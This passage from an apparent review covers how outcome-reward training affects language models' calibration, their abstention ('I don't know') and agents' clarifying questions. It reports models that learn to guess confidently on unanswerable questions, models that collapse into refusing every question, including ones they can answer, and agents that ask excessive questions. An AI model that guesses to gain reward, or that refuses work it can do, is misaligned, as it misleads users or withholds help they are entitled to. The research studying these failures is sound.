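RLCR was less accurate than GRPO in every row, so it does seem to reduce this model's accuracy, although the size of the loss varies a lot. Fan and colleagues trained each model three times and found gaps of two to three points, a little under twice the standard error. Ni and colleagues found the largest loss. On one competition set, their RLCR model scored 63.5%, compared with 69.8% for the model before any training, which may point to a problem with that run. On MATH-500, the easiest of their five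 sets, RLCR was no less accurate than GRPO. This is consistent with RLCR's reward giving a weaker incentive to improve on questions the model usually gets wrong.

DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in every row, but it didn't always match GRPO. It was better calibrated than RLCR only in its creators' own experiment. The accuracy gap may depend on the setup, since *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports accuracy of 65.3% for RLCR and 64.7% for DCPO.

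DCPO's calibration also carried over less well than RLCR's to new subjects. When Ni and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on factual questions, ECE was 0.483 for DCPO and 0.354 for RLCR. DCPO's average confidence on these questions was 78%, but its accuracy was 32%. Fan and colleagues also found that RLCR was better calibrated than DCPO when they moved models from mathematics to code and from code to mathematics.

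Their paper describes another weakness that affects deferral, which is that models tend to use only a few values when they write their confidence as text. On code, the DCPO-trained model gave half of all answers its highest confidence value, so no confidence threshold could pick out a smaller, safer set.

Improving calibration need not reduce accuracy if a separate component estimates confidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while writing. They trained it on answers already produced and graded during GRPO. The language model was unchanged, so its accuracy stayed at 63.8%. The network's ECE was 0.096, and on factual questions one version had an ECE of 0.104. But the method needs access to the model's internals, and it doesn't improve the model's own statements about its confidence.

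Ni and colleagues trained a network on the hidden states of the finished GRPO model, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.87, so the hidden states still carried information about correctness. This also undercuts Ma and colleagues' conclusion that outcome training had distorted the model's internal representation. They inferred this from a classifier with an AUROC of only 0.575, but its only inputs were the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

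A model's accuracy can also drop without a loss of ability if it declines to answer some questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore measures "forced accuracy", with abstention disabled. By this measure, its calibration method largely preserved the ability gained from outcome training.

### Confidence in a single decision

Agents express many decisions as one token, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) took the probability of that token as the model's confidence. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the correct label, on three sizes of Qwen3 with 500 training examples per task. Two tasks were multiple-choice questions, and two required the model to judge whether a message was safe.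 The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model, with ECE in brackets.

| Task | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with decision-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% (0.168) | 81.3% (0.060) | 83.8% (0.148) | 82.4% (0.106) |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 91.6% (0.072) | 91.8% (0.043) | 94.4% (0.049) | 95.6% (0.018) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8% (0.173) | 88.1% (0.039) | 88.8% (0.107) | 88.5% (0.071) |
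| XSTest (not in training) | 83.6% (0.155) | 86.8% (0.068) | 86.2% (0.135) | 88.7% (0.064) |

Across the three model sizes and four tasks, GRPO was more accurate than supervised training in 11 of 12 comparisons but worse calibrated in all 12. Its ECE was still lower than the starting model's in all 12, mostly because more of its decisions were right. GRPO did little to reduce the starting model's overconfidence, and nearly all of its decisions still had a probability close to 1.

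The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the GRPO models reasoned before deciding, whereas the supervised models gave the label immediately. Yaldiz and colleagues' diagnosis suggests that this difference matters. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and in at least 94% of the responses the decision token had a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so it had few lower-confidence decisions to reinforce.

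They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different label on another question. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new label again had a probability near 1. The decision token seems to copy the reasoning's conclusion, however doubtful it is. A supervised model that reasons first might therefore be just as overconfident, but they didn't test one.

To fix this, Yaldiz and colleagues remove the GRPO signal from the decision token and train that token directly. The target puts all the probability on the chosen label if the decision is right, and spreads it evenly over all the options if the decision is wrong. They chose an even spread because pushing the chosen label's probability lower could flip the label and make the decision contradict the reasoning.

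This target leaves some overconfidence even if training works perfectly. With K options and a chance p of being right, the average target for the chosen label is p + (1 − p)/K. For a choice between "Safe" and "Unsafe", the average target is 0.9 for a decision with an 80% chance of being right. An agent that acts only when its confidence is at least 0.9 would therefore act on decisions that are wrong one time in five.

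The new loss lowered ECE compared with plain GRPO in all 12 cases and mostly preserved accuracy, which fell by at most 2.7 points. On the two safety tasks, Yaldiz and colleagues also tried a simpler correction on the plain GRPO models, using labelled examples to fit a curve that maps confidence to accuracy. This gave a lower ECE than the new loss alone in five of six comparisons. On XSTest, for example, it reduced the 8-billion-parameter GRPO model's ECE from 0.135 to 0.016, even though the labelled examples came from the other safety task.

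## Saying "I don't know": lost under outcome rewards, and the rewards meant to bring it back

When a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the simplest way for it to handle low confidence is to abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Outcome-based training can remove this behavior.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on DeepScaleR, the mathematics dataset that Ma and colleagues also used. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, including "I don't know", even though every prompt told the model to say this if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The largest falls in refusal rate exceeded 80%. After training, the other three models each refused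 at most 1% of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by altering ones from DeepScaleR. For example, a question about subsets of the numbers 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged 87% of them correct. The table shows each result without and with the unanswerable problems.

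| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

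The smallest model barely changed, though it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when such questions made up 30% of its training problems. The drops in accuracy were mostly small. The largest were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

This reward teaches a model to spot defective questions, but not to hold back on sound questions that it will probably get wrong. Let u be the chance, judging by its wording, that a question has no answer, and p the model's chance of answering correctly if it has one. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u) × p. On a clearly solvable problem, u is 0, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right still earns more on average than "I don't know". Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, which is a broader skill. The factual test can't show whether they did, because it contains only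 unanswerable questions, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100%.

### Which stage of training does the damage

Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know" as a refusal, so "this can't be determined" didn't count. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that includes caveats, clarifications and partial answers. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which rest on false premises or leave out essential details. A Llama model judged whether each reply abstained, and it was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample.

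To find which training stage reduced abstention, they tested Tülu 3, a family of open models with a version released after each stage of post-training. The 8-billion-parameter model starts from the Llama 3.1 base model and goes through instruction tuning, DPO, and then PPO with outcome rewards from automatic checks on mathematics and instruction following. In most categories, instruction tuning and DPO raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The PPO stage lowered it, and the 70-billion-parameter version showed consistent results. Outcome rewards aren't the only cause of lost abstention, however, because instruction tuning had already sharply reduced it on questions that lacked a key detail.

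Kirichenko and colleagues also report that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. This is weaker evidence about outcome rewards, because both of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, learned by imitating reasoning written by another model. It does suggest where the failure lies. The models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so in some cases they seem to have noticed the problem and answered anyway. (Some of the doubt may be habit, since s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.)

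### Why guessing pays

The standard explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. On a four-option question about which the model knows nothing, a random guess scores 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to benchmarks as well as to training, since most benchmarks grade answers this way.

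Under GRPO, outcome rewards make abstention less likely on questions the model can sometimes answer and never make it more likely on the others. If a group contains at least one right answer, an abstention gets the same negative advantage as a mistake. If the group contains no right answer, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing about whether abstaining was better than being wrong. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model's abstention rate quickly fell almost to zero under a reward with only two values.

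Telling a trained model the penalty for errors does little to restore abstention. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in arithmetic, medicine and science, with prompts that allowed them to abstain and stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At one point per right answer and a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question if it answers everything, while abstaining scores zero.

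Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a system prompt that described the kinds of question that call for abstention, but their models only had to recognise those questions. The models in the penalty experiment had to estimate their own chance of error and compare it with the stakes, which is closer to what an agent needs to do.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors more than abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering then earns

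p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

on average, which is positive when p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with λ = 9 it is 0.9. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.4 on average under the first penalty and −2 under the second.

This is the decision threshold from the first section in another form. If the loss is 100 for a wrong action and 10 for deferring, acting instead of deferring reduces the loss by 10 when the action is right and increases it by 90 when it is wrong. The matching penalty is therefore λ = 90/10 = 9.

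Wei and colleagues used GRPO with λ = 1 to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. A larger language model graded the replies. The table shows two of the four combinations of model and retrieval setting. The "none" rows show results before this training, and the last column gives the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

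| Model and setting | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Llama, with documents | two-valued | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Llama, with documents | three-valued | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| Qwen, without documents | none | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | 39% |
| Qwen, without documents | two-valued | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 35% |
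| Qwen, without documents | three-valued | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 74% |

With documents, the three-valued reward more than halved Llama's wrong answers, and Llama still gave more right answers than before training. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the two-valued reward. Without documents, Qwen gave fewer right answers but avoided more than four-fifths of its wrong ones.

The abstentions were also well placed. On difficult questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time. It kept answering questions it could handle, even outside the training domain. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Wei and colleagues compared it with a model trained to imitate examples that gave "I don't know" as the correct reply to any question it had failed in all 256 attempts. That model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems,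 though the original Llama model had answered 83% of GSM8K correctly.

The reward for abstaining moves the threshold too. If an abstention earns 0.5 instead of 0, with λ still at 1, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 75%. With this change, Llama's abstention rate rose from 24.0% to 33.7%. A reward of −0.5 lowers the threshold to 25%, and the rate fell to 15.4%. Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward of 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness" score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as zero. If it counted each abstention as half a point, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would score 51.6, and the one trained with the neutral reward 49.2.

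A model that never answers gets 0 on the same score. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the models trained with the three-valued reward scored between −0.6 and −7.7. Training had greatly reduced their wrong answers, but they would still have scored slightly better by refusing every question.

### Raising the penalty

A penalty of 1 suits a setting where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. For higher stakes, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of the penalty λ. They call this method Reinforced Hesitation and tested it mainly with Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie.

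Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

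Training with a penalty of λ = 20 produced a model that never answered and so earned nothing, although a better policy existed. When Mohamadi and colleagues graded the λ = 10 model with the same penalty of 20, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle, because more than 99% of the answers it gave were right.

The trade-off was milder on ordinary mathematics. When Qwen3.5-4B was trained on the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset, raising the penalty from zero to λ = 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, raised accuracy among answered problems from 88.6% to 95.8%, and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. With λ = 1, the model still answered 87.6% of all problems correctly and got 6.25% wrong.

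A model that abstains can pass hard questions to another model, as an agent does when it defers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the λ = 10 model first. If it abstained, the problem went to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to the model trained without a penalty. The sequence solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem, while a majority vote over 16 samples from the last model solved 91.1%. Leaving out the last model reduced wrong answers from 10.0% to 6.9% but left 4.6% of the problems unanswered.

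A model may also abstain on a question once and answer it the next time. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 model the same puzzle up to 64 times and kept the first response that wasn't an abstention, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Roughly four in five of the extra answers were right. Since λ = 1 makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, the model had been abstaining on many puzzles it should have answered. Users can also get past an "I don't know" by asking again, which makes wrong answers more common.

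### How training can silence a model

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a three-valued reward can push a model into abstaining on every question, including those it can answer. The silent model at λ = 20 is consistent with this explanation.

That state is hard to escape because abstentions alone give the model nothing to learn from. Suppose GRPO samples eight replies to a question and all eight abstain. Every reward is 0, so every reply matches the group mean and gets an advantage of zero. The group then provides no training signal on that question, even if the model would have answered it correctly. If a model answers a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight will contain only abstentions.

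This explains why a silent model stays silent, but not how it became silent in the first place. Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse:

1. Answering every question loses points on average, meaning that average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
2. The decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, with an internal signal of limited range to tell the questions apart. A push towards abstaining on hard questions then also affects easy ones.
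3. Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training, not something a program decides afterwards from a reported confidence.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

To see how the conditions combine, suppose λ is 9, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on half its training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. The average reward is 0.5 for answering an easy question and −7 for answering a hard one, so answering everything averages −3.25 per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which averages 0.25 over all questions. But a model that mostly adjusts a shared tendency to answer will at first learn to answer less often on both halves. With λ = 1, the same model would average 0.15 by answering everything, and the first condition would fail.

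Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, log(a/(1 − a)). Training changes v at the rate

a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting value and β is again the strength of the drift penalty. The first two terms in the brackets are the average gain from answering. The last is the pull back towards the starting behaviour. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but about 0.001 when a is 0.001. As the model falls silent, the reward for answering easy questions stops having any effect, and so does the drift penalty that developers rely on to prevent such changes.

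A developer who watched only the average reward would miss this problem and think the training run had succeeded. In the example, the average reward rises from −3.25 to 0 as the model stops answering. That is nearly all of the possible improvement, since the best possible average is 0.25.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions the model could answer with ones it mostly couldn't, in proportions that met the first condition. They limited the first token of each reply to two options, answer or refuse, so they could measure the exact probability of answering. For these runs they used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

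On 500 held-out questions that were easy for the model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept its knowledge. As a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

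The 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. This was a single run, so the timing may vary. Stopping after a few hundred or a few thousand steps would have produced a model that almost never answered.

### Two tempting repairs, and the one they propose

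Discarding groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sampling new ones is only an apparent repair. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected effect of the reward per sampled reply unchanged. Training takes fewer steps, but each step needs many more samples.

Raising λ doesn't reliably set the intended threshold under GRPO either. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Once answers are rare, training therefore favours answering whenever p is above 0.5. A developer who set λ = 9 to get a threshold of 0.9 would be encouraging answers with a 60% chance of being right.

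Che and colleagues' own repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c. It earns

α × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and a program applies the threshold after training. This is close to the Brier-score reward of RLCR, which corresponds to α = 1. They recommend a larger weight to avoid the weakness of RLCR noted earlier, that a model gains almost nothing by improving on the hardest questions.

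With α = 2, the share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered at the deployment threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model, which was run only once, answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. However, the confidence values came from a small added layer that read the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model writes out, although RLCR's results suggest that this could work too. The method also depends on the confidence values being accurate for the questions at hand, and RLCR's were far too low on CommonsenseQA.

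### Why TruthRL kept answering

Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL reduced wrong answers without making the model always abstain. TruthRL used a penalty of λ = 1, so GRPO's tendency to turn every penalty into 1 made no difference. They also suggest that its training data may not have met the first condition, since retrieved documents make questions easier.

Wei and colleagues' figures support this for the runs with documents. Before training, Llama was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it answered and Qwen on 56%. Both are above the 50% threshold, so answering everything would probably have earned points.

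The explanation doesn't cover the runs without documents. Llama started at 47% and Qwen at 39% in those runs, and even after training with the two-valued reward, which made them answer nearly everything, they were right only 43% and 35% of the time. If those models also trained without documents, answering everything would have lost points on average, yet they still answered 55% and 34% of the questions. One of the explanation's other conditions may have failed. TruthRL's models could write a refusal in their own words, so no fixed first token marked the decision, and Che and colleagues have not tested that case. The average loss from answering everything was also small at λ = 1, so the models may have learned to tell questions apart before the reward could push them into refusing everything.

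The Knights and Knaves results fit the idea that the size of the loss matters. The table gives the average score for answering every puzzle, assuming the 84% accuracy the model reached without a penalty.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Score for answering everything | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.68 | abstained mainly on hard puzzles |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.52 | abstained mainly on hard puzzles |
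| 5 | 0.83 | +0.04 | abstained mainly on hard puzzles |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.76 | nearly silent at step 80, then recovered |
| 20 | 0.95 | −2.36 | silent |

Trouble appears at exactly the penalty where answering every question starts to lose points. This match is only suggestive, because accuracy was lower early in training, when answering everything may have lost points at the smaller penalties too. Developers can still run a simple check before choosing λ by measuring the model's accuracy on the training questions with abstention disabled and comparing it with λ/(1 + λ). If accuracy is well below that value, they can start with a smaller penalty or remove some of the hardest questions. During training, they should track the abstention rate on questions the model is known to answer correctly, since the average reward won't reveal a collapse.

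### A confidence target in the prompt

A fixed λ also commits the model to one threshold, whereas users may want a guess about a film and near certainty about a drug dose. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single mathematics model to handle every penalty by choosing λ at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. ERT, an earlier method with the same aim, failed more completely, and its rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the stated target.

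*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces ERT's failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the user wants answers only when the chance of being right exceeds a target t, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. In a group of four right and four wrong answers, a target of 0.5 gives rewards of +1 and −1, and the advantages are the same. A target of 0.9 gives rewards of +1 and −9, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The model therefore gets the same feedback whichever target is in its prompt.

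Only groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some information about the target, and these were rare in training. The other groups lose this information through the same cancellation that Che and colleagues derived for groups with a single answer.

The paper's method, RLEC, makes three changes:

1. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, a wrong answer then gets −1 with the lower target and −5 with the higher one.
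2. It multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. This keeps very high targets from dominating training and leaves the threshold where it was, because the gain and the loss shrink in proportion.
3. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties start at full strength and become milder.

Removing the division by the standard deviation was necessary but not sufficient for the model to abstain at different rates for different targets. The rates almost coincided when the researchers restored the division, and also when they left it out but started b at 1. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. Normalisation may not explain the weak response in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment, because Dr. GRPO, the algorithm they used for the puzzles, doesn't divide by the standard deviation either.

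The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with targets from 0 to 0.9, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target. On competition mathematics, it responded even to steps of 0.01. RLCR's written confidence values were all multiples of 0.1, so a program can't use them to set finer thresholds.

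With the target at 0, which tells the model always to answer, average accuracy was within about half a point of ordinary outcome training for both models. But RLEC was not clearly better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the same abstention rate, the larger model made similar numbers of errors under both methods. On a score that adds up gains and losses across all targets, RLEC was ahead for the larger model (0.188 against 0.146) and behind for the smaller one (0.153 against 0.173). RLEC's practical advantages are that the model itself decides whether to answer and can become more cautious than RLCR's confidence values allow.

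RLEC's weakest results were on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger model got only 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. Across the ten accuracy targets, it fell short of the target by 0.368 on average, while a model that stayed at 8.3% accuracy at every target would fall short by 0.375. RLEC abstained on many of these questions and so avoided much of the penalty for wrong answers, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable than when it had to answer every question. A user who asked for 90% certainty about an obscure fact would get an answer less often, and that answer would probably still be wrong.

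## Agents rewarded for finishing tasks: when they ask for help and when they guess

A model answering quiz questions has nobody to ask, so it can only guess or abstain. An agent often works for someone who knows the fact it is missing. When the reward depends only on whether the result is right or wrong, saying "I don't know" is never rewarded, but asking a question can lead to a reward because the reply may help the agent finish the task. So whether an agent learns to ask depends on what happens in the training environment after it asks.

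### When a completion reward favours asking

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and a request leaves out a detail. The agent succeeds 30% of the time if it guesses the detail and 90% of the time if it asks and gets an answer. If half the attempts in a GRPO group ask and half guess, the expected average reward for the group is 0.6. The attempts that ask get 0.9 on average, which is 0.3 above the group average, so training makes asking more likely even though the question itself earns no reward.

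Now suppose that nobody answers during training and that asking ends the attempt. Asking earns nothing and guessing still earns 0.3, so the agent learns to guess under the same reward, even though 70% of its guesses fail. If a user answers a fraction *a* of the questions and an unanswered question ends the attempt, asking earns 0.9*a*, which beats guessing only when *a* is above one third.

The opposite problem, asking too often, arises when the agent can continue after a question whether or not anyone replies. Asking then never lowers its chance of finishing, and a completion reward doesn't account for the user's time. A question that raises the chance of success from 89% to 90% therefore increases the agent's expected reward, even if the interruption outweighs that gain by taking away 5% of the task's value to the user, in which case the agent should not ask.

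For *BENCH2ROBUST* (2026), Chen, Nguyen and colleagues built an environment of simulated customer-service tasks in which they made tools fail. In some tasks the agent could recover by trying the same tool again, and in others only by switching to a different tool. In the rest no route worked, so the agent should have stopped and escalated, but the benchmark's scorer gives no credit for doing so. The reward was up to 1 for completing a task and up to 0.3 for carrying out some of the required steps, so an agent that stopped at once could never earn more than one that kept trying.

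Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't reward abstaining, because doing so might have led the agent to give up on tasks it could finish. Their worry is reasonable, given the models that learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. Instead, they included guidance in the prompt for the agent to escalate once it ran out of options. Training made Qwen3-4B better at recovering from failures. Without that guidance at test time, it completed 26.4% of held-out tasks with failing tools, up from 20.1% before training. But the test included only tasks that an agent could still complete, so it doesn't show whether the agent learned when to stop.

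### Training with a user who answers

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained agents with a simulated user who answers their questions. They had a language model rewrite precise requests as vague ones, which cut descriptions of software bugs from an average of 194 words to 11 and research questions from 97 words to 18. GPT-5-Nano played the user and could see the original request.

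In the software task, the agent had to find the functions in a code repository that needed changing. Sun and colleagues scored it by F1, which is high only when the agent names most of the right functions and few wrong ones. Agents trained without the option to ask scored 64.5 on precise requests and 44.1 on vague ones. Letting an untrained model ask questions didn't help. An agent trained with the researchers' full reward scored 56.3 on vague requests, closing about 60% of the gap between vague and precise requests.

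That full reward has three parts. The first is task success, and the second, for "proactivity", depends on how much effort the agent's questions cost the user:

- A low-effort question is one the user can answer from the original request. If all questions are of this kind, the agent gains 0.05.
- A medium-effort question asks for something the request doesn't contain, so the user thinks about it and replies "I don't know". Each one costs 0.1.
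- A high-effort question would make the user do extra work, such as reading documentation. Each one costs 0.5.

The third part, "personalization", rewards agents for following a user's preferences about questions. For example, some simulated users accept only one question at a time, and others accept only multiple-choice questions.

The table shows the results for Seed-OSS-36B, the open model that Sun and colleagues trained. The research task required searching a collection of documents, and its task score is the percentage of correct answers.

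| Training reward | Software: task | Software: proactivity | Software: personalization | Research: task | Research: proactivity | Research: personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| All except proactivity | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

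Sun and colleagues write that agents trained only on task success gradually got worse at both proactivity and personalization. However, the final scores show a clear decline only in personalization, which fell by 12 points on the software task and 17 on the research task. Proactivity fell by about one point on the software task and rose by two on the research task. The personalization score covers only sessions in which the agent asked something, so its decline shows that the agents paid less attention to how users wanted to be asked, not that they stopped asking.

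The proactivity score can't settle that question either, because a low score can come from an agent that asks badly or from one that guesses without asking. An agent gets 1 for a session that took the user little effort and 0 otherwise. One high-effort question is enough for a 0, even after several good ones. An agent that asks nothing and returns a wrong answer also gets 0, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

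Without a reward for proactivity, asking too many questions was the more common failure. In preliminary runs with neither the bonus nor the penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and only 51% of them were good. This is expected when an agent is rewarded for completion, the user is patient, and questions carry no penalty. With the penalties alone, the agent asked 0.81 questions, 90% of them good. Adding the bonus raised this to 1.10 questions, 93% of them good. Penalizing bad questions also discouraged good ones, which fell from 2.39 with neither the bonus nor the penalties to 1.02 with both.

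The agent trained with all three rewards asked fewer questions than the one trained without the proactivity reward, but did slightly better on both tasks. Sun and colleagues think the second agent did worse because it asked many low-quality questions instead of addressing what was blocking it. That explanation fits the question counts, but on the software task, the agent trained on task success alone did as well as the one trained with all three rewards, so low-quality questions can't have done much harm there.

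The training formula weakens the penalties by limiting each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group's average. An attempt that scores 0 on the task can lose only its small bonuses, however many high-effort questions it asks. The penalties therefore matter mostly when the agent succeeds, although a user would be most annoyed by a failed attempt full of questions.

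Sun and colleagues also tested the agents with 33 people who had programming experience, in 300 sessions that each started from a short request. The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. Their average overall rating was 3.75 for the trained agent, up from 3.45 for the untrained model and close to GPT-5's 3.79. But the trained agent resolved only 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training and 85% for GPT-5. Some participants complained that the agent asked generic or excessive questions, or kept asking for details they couldn't provide. A simulated user that has the complete request can answer such questions more often than a real user can.

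### Gaps that appear only during the work

An 11-word bug report is visibly incomplete, so an agent can learn to ask before it starts. In practice, though, an agent may discover only halfway through a task that it lacks something it needs. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, presents 300 tasks built around this situation. Half are software repairs, and half require a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

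Trained annotators started from complete tasks and introduced three to five gaps in each. In 42% of the gaps a necessary value is missing, in 36% the request has several reasonable readings, and in 22% two instructions contradict each other. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California, but the schools named in it are in the south. The annotators rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching the files or trying common defaults.

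The agent can call a tool named ask_human, which passes its question to a language model that has a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". To check that agents discover the gaps while working, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks without access to the database. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

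Their measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

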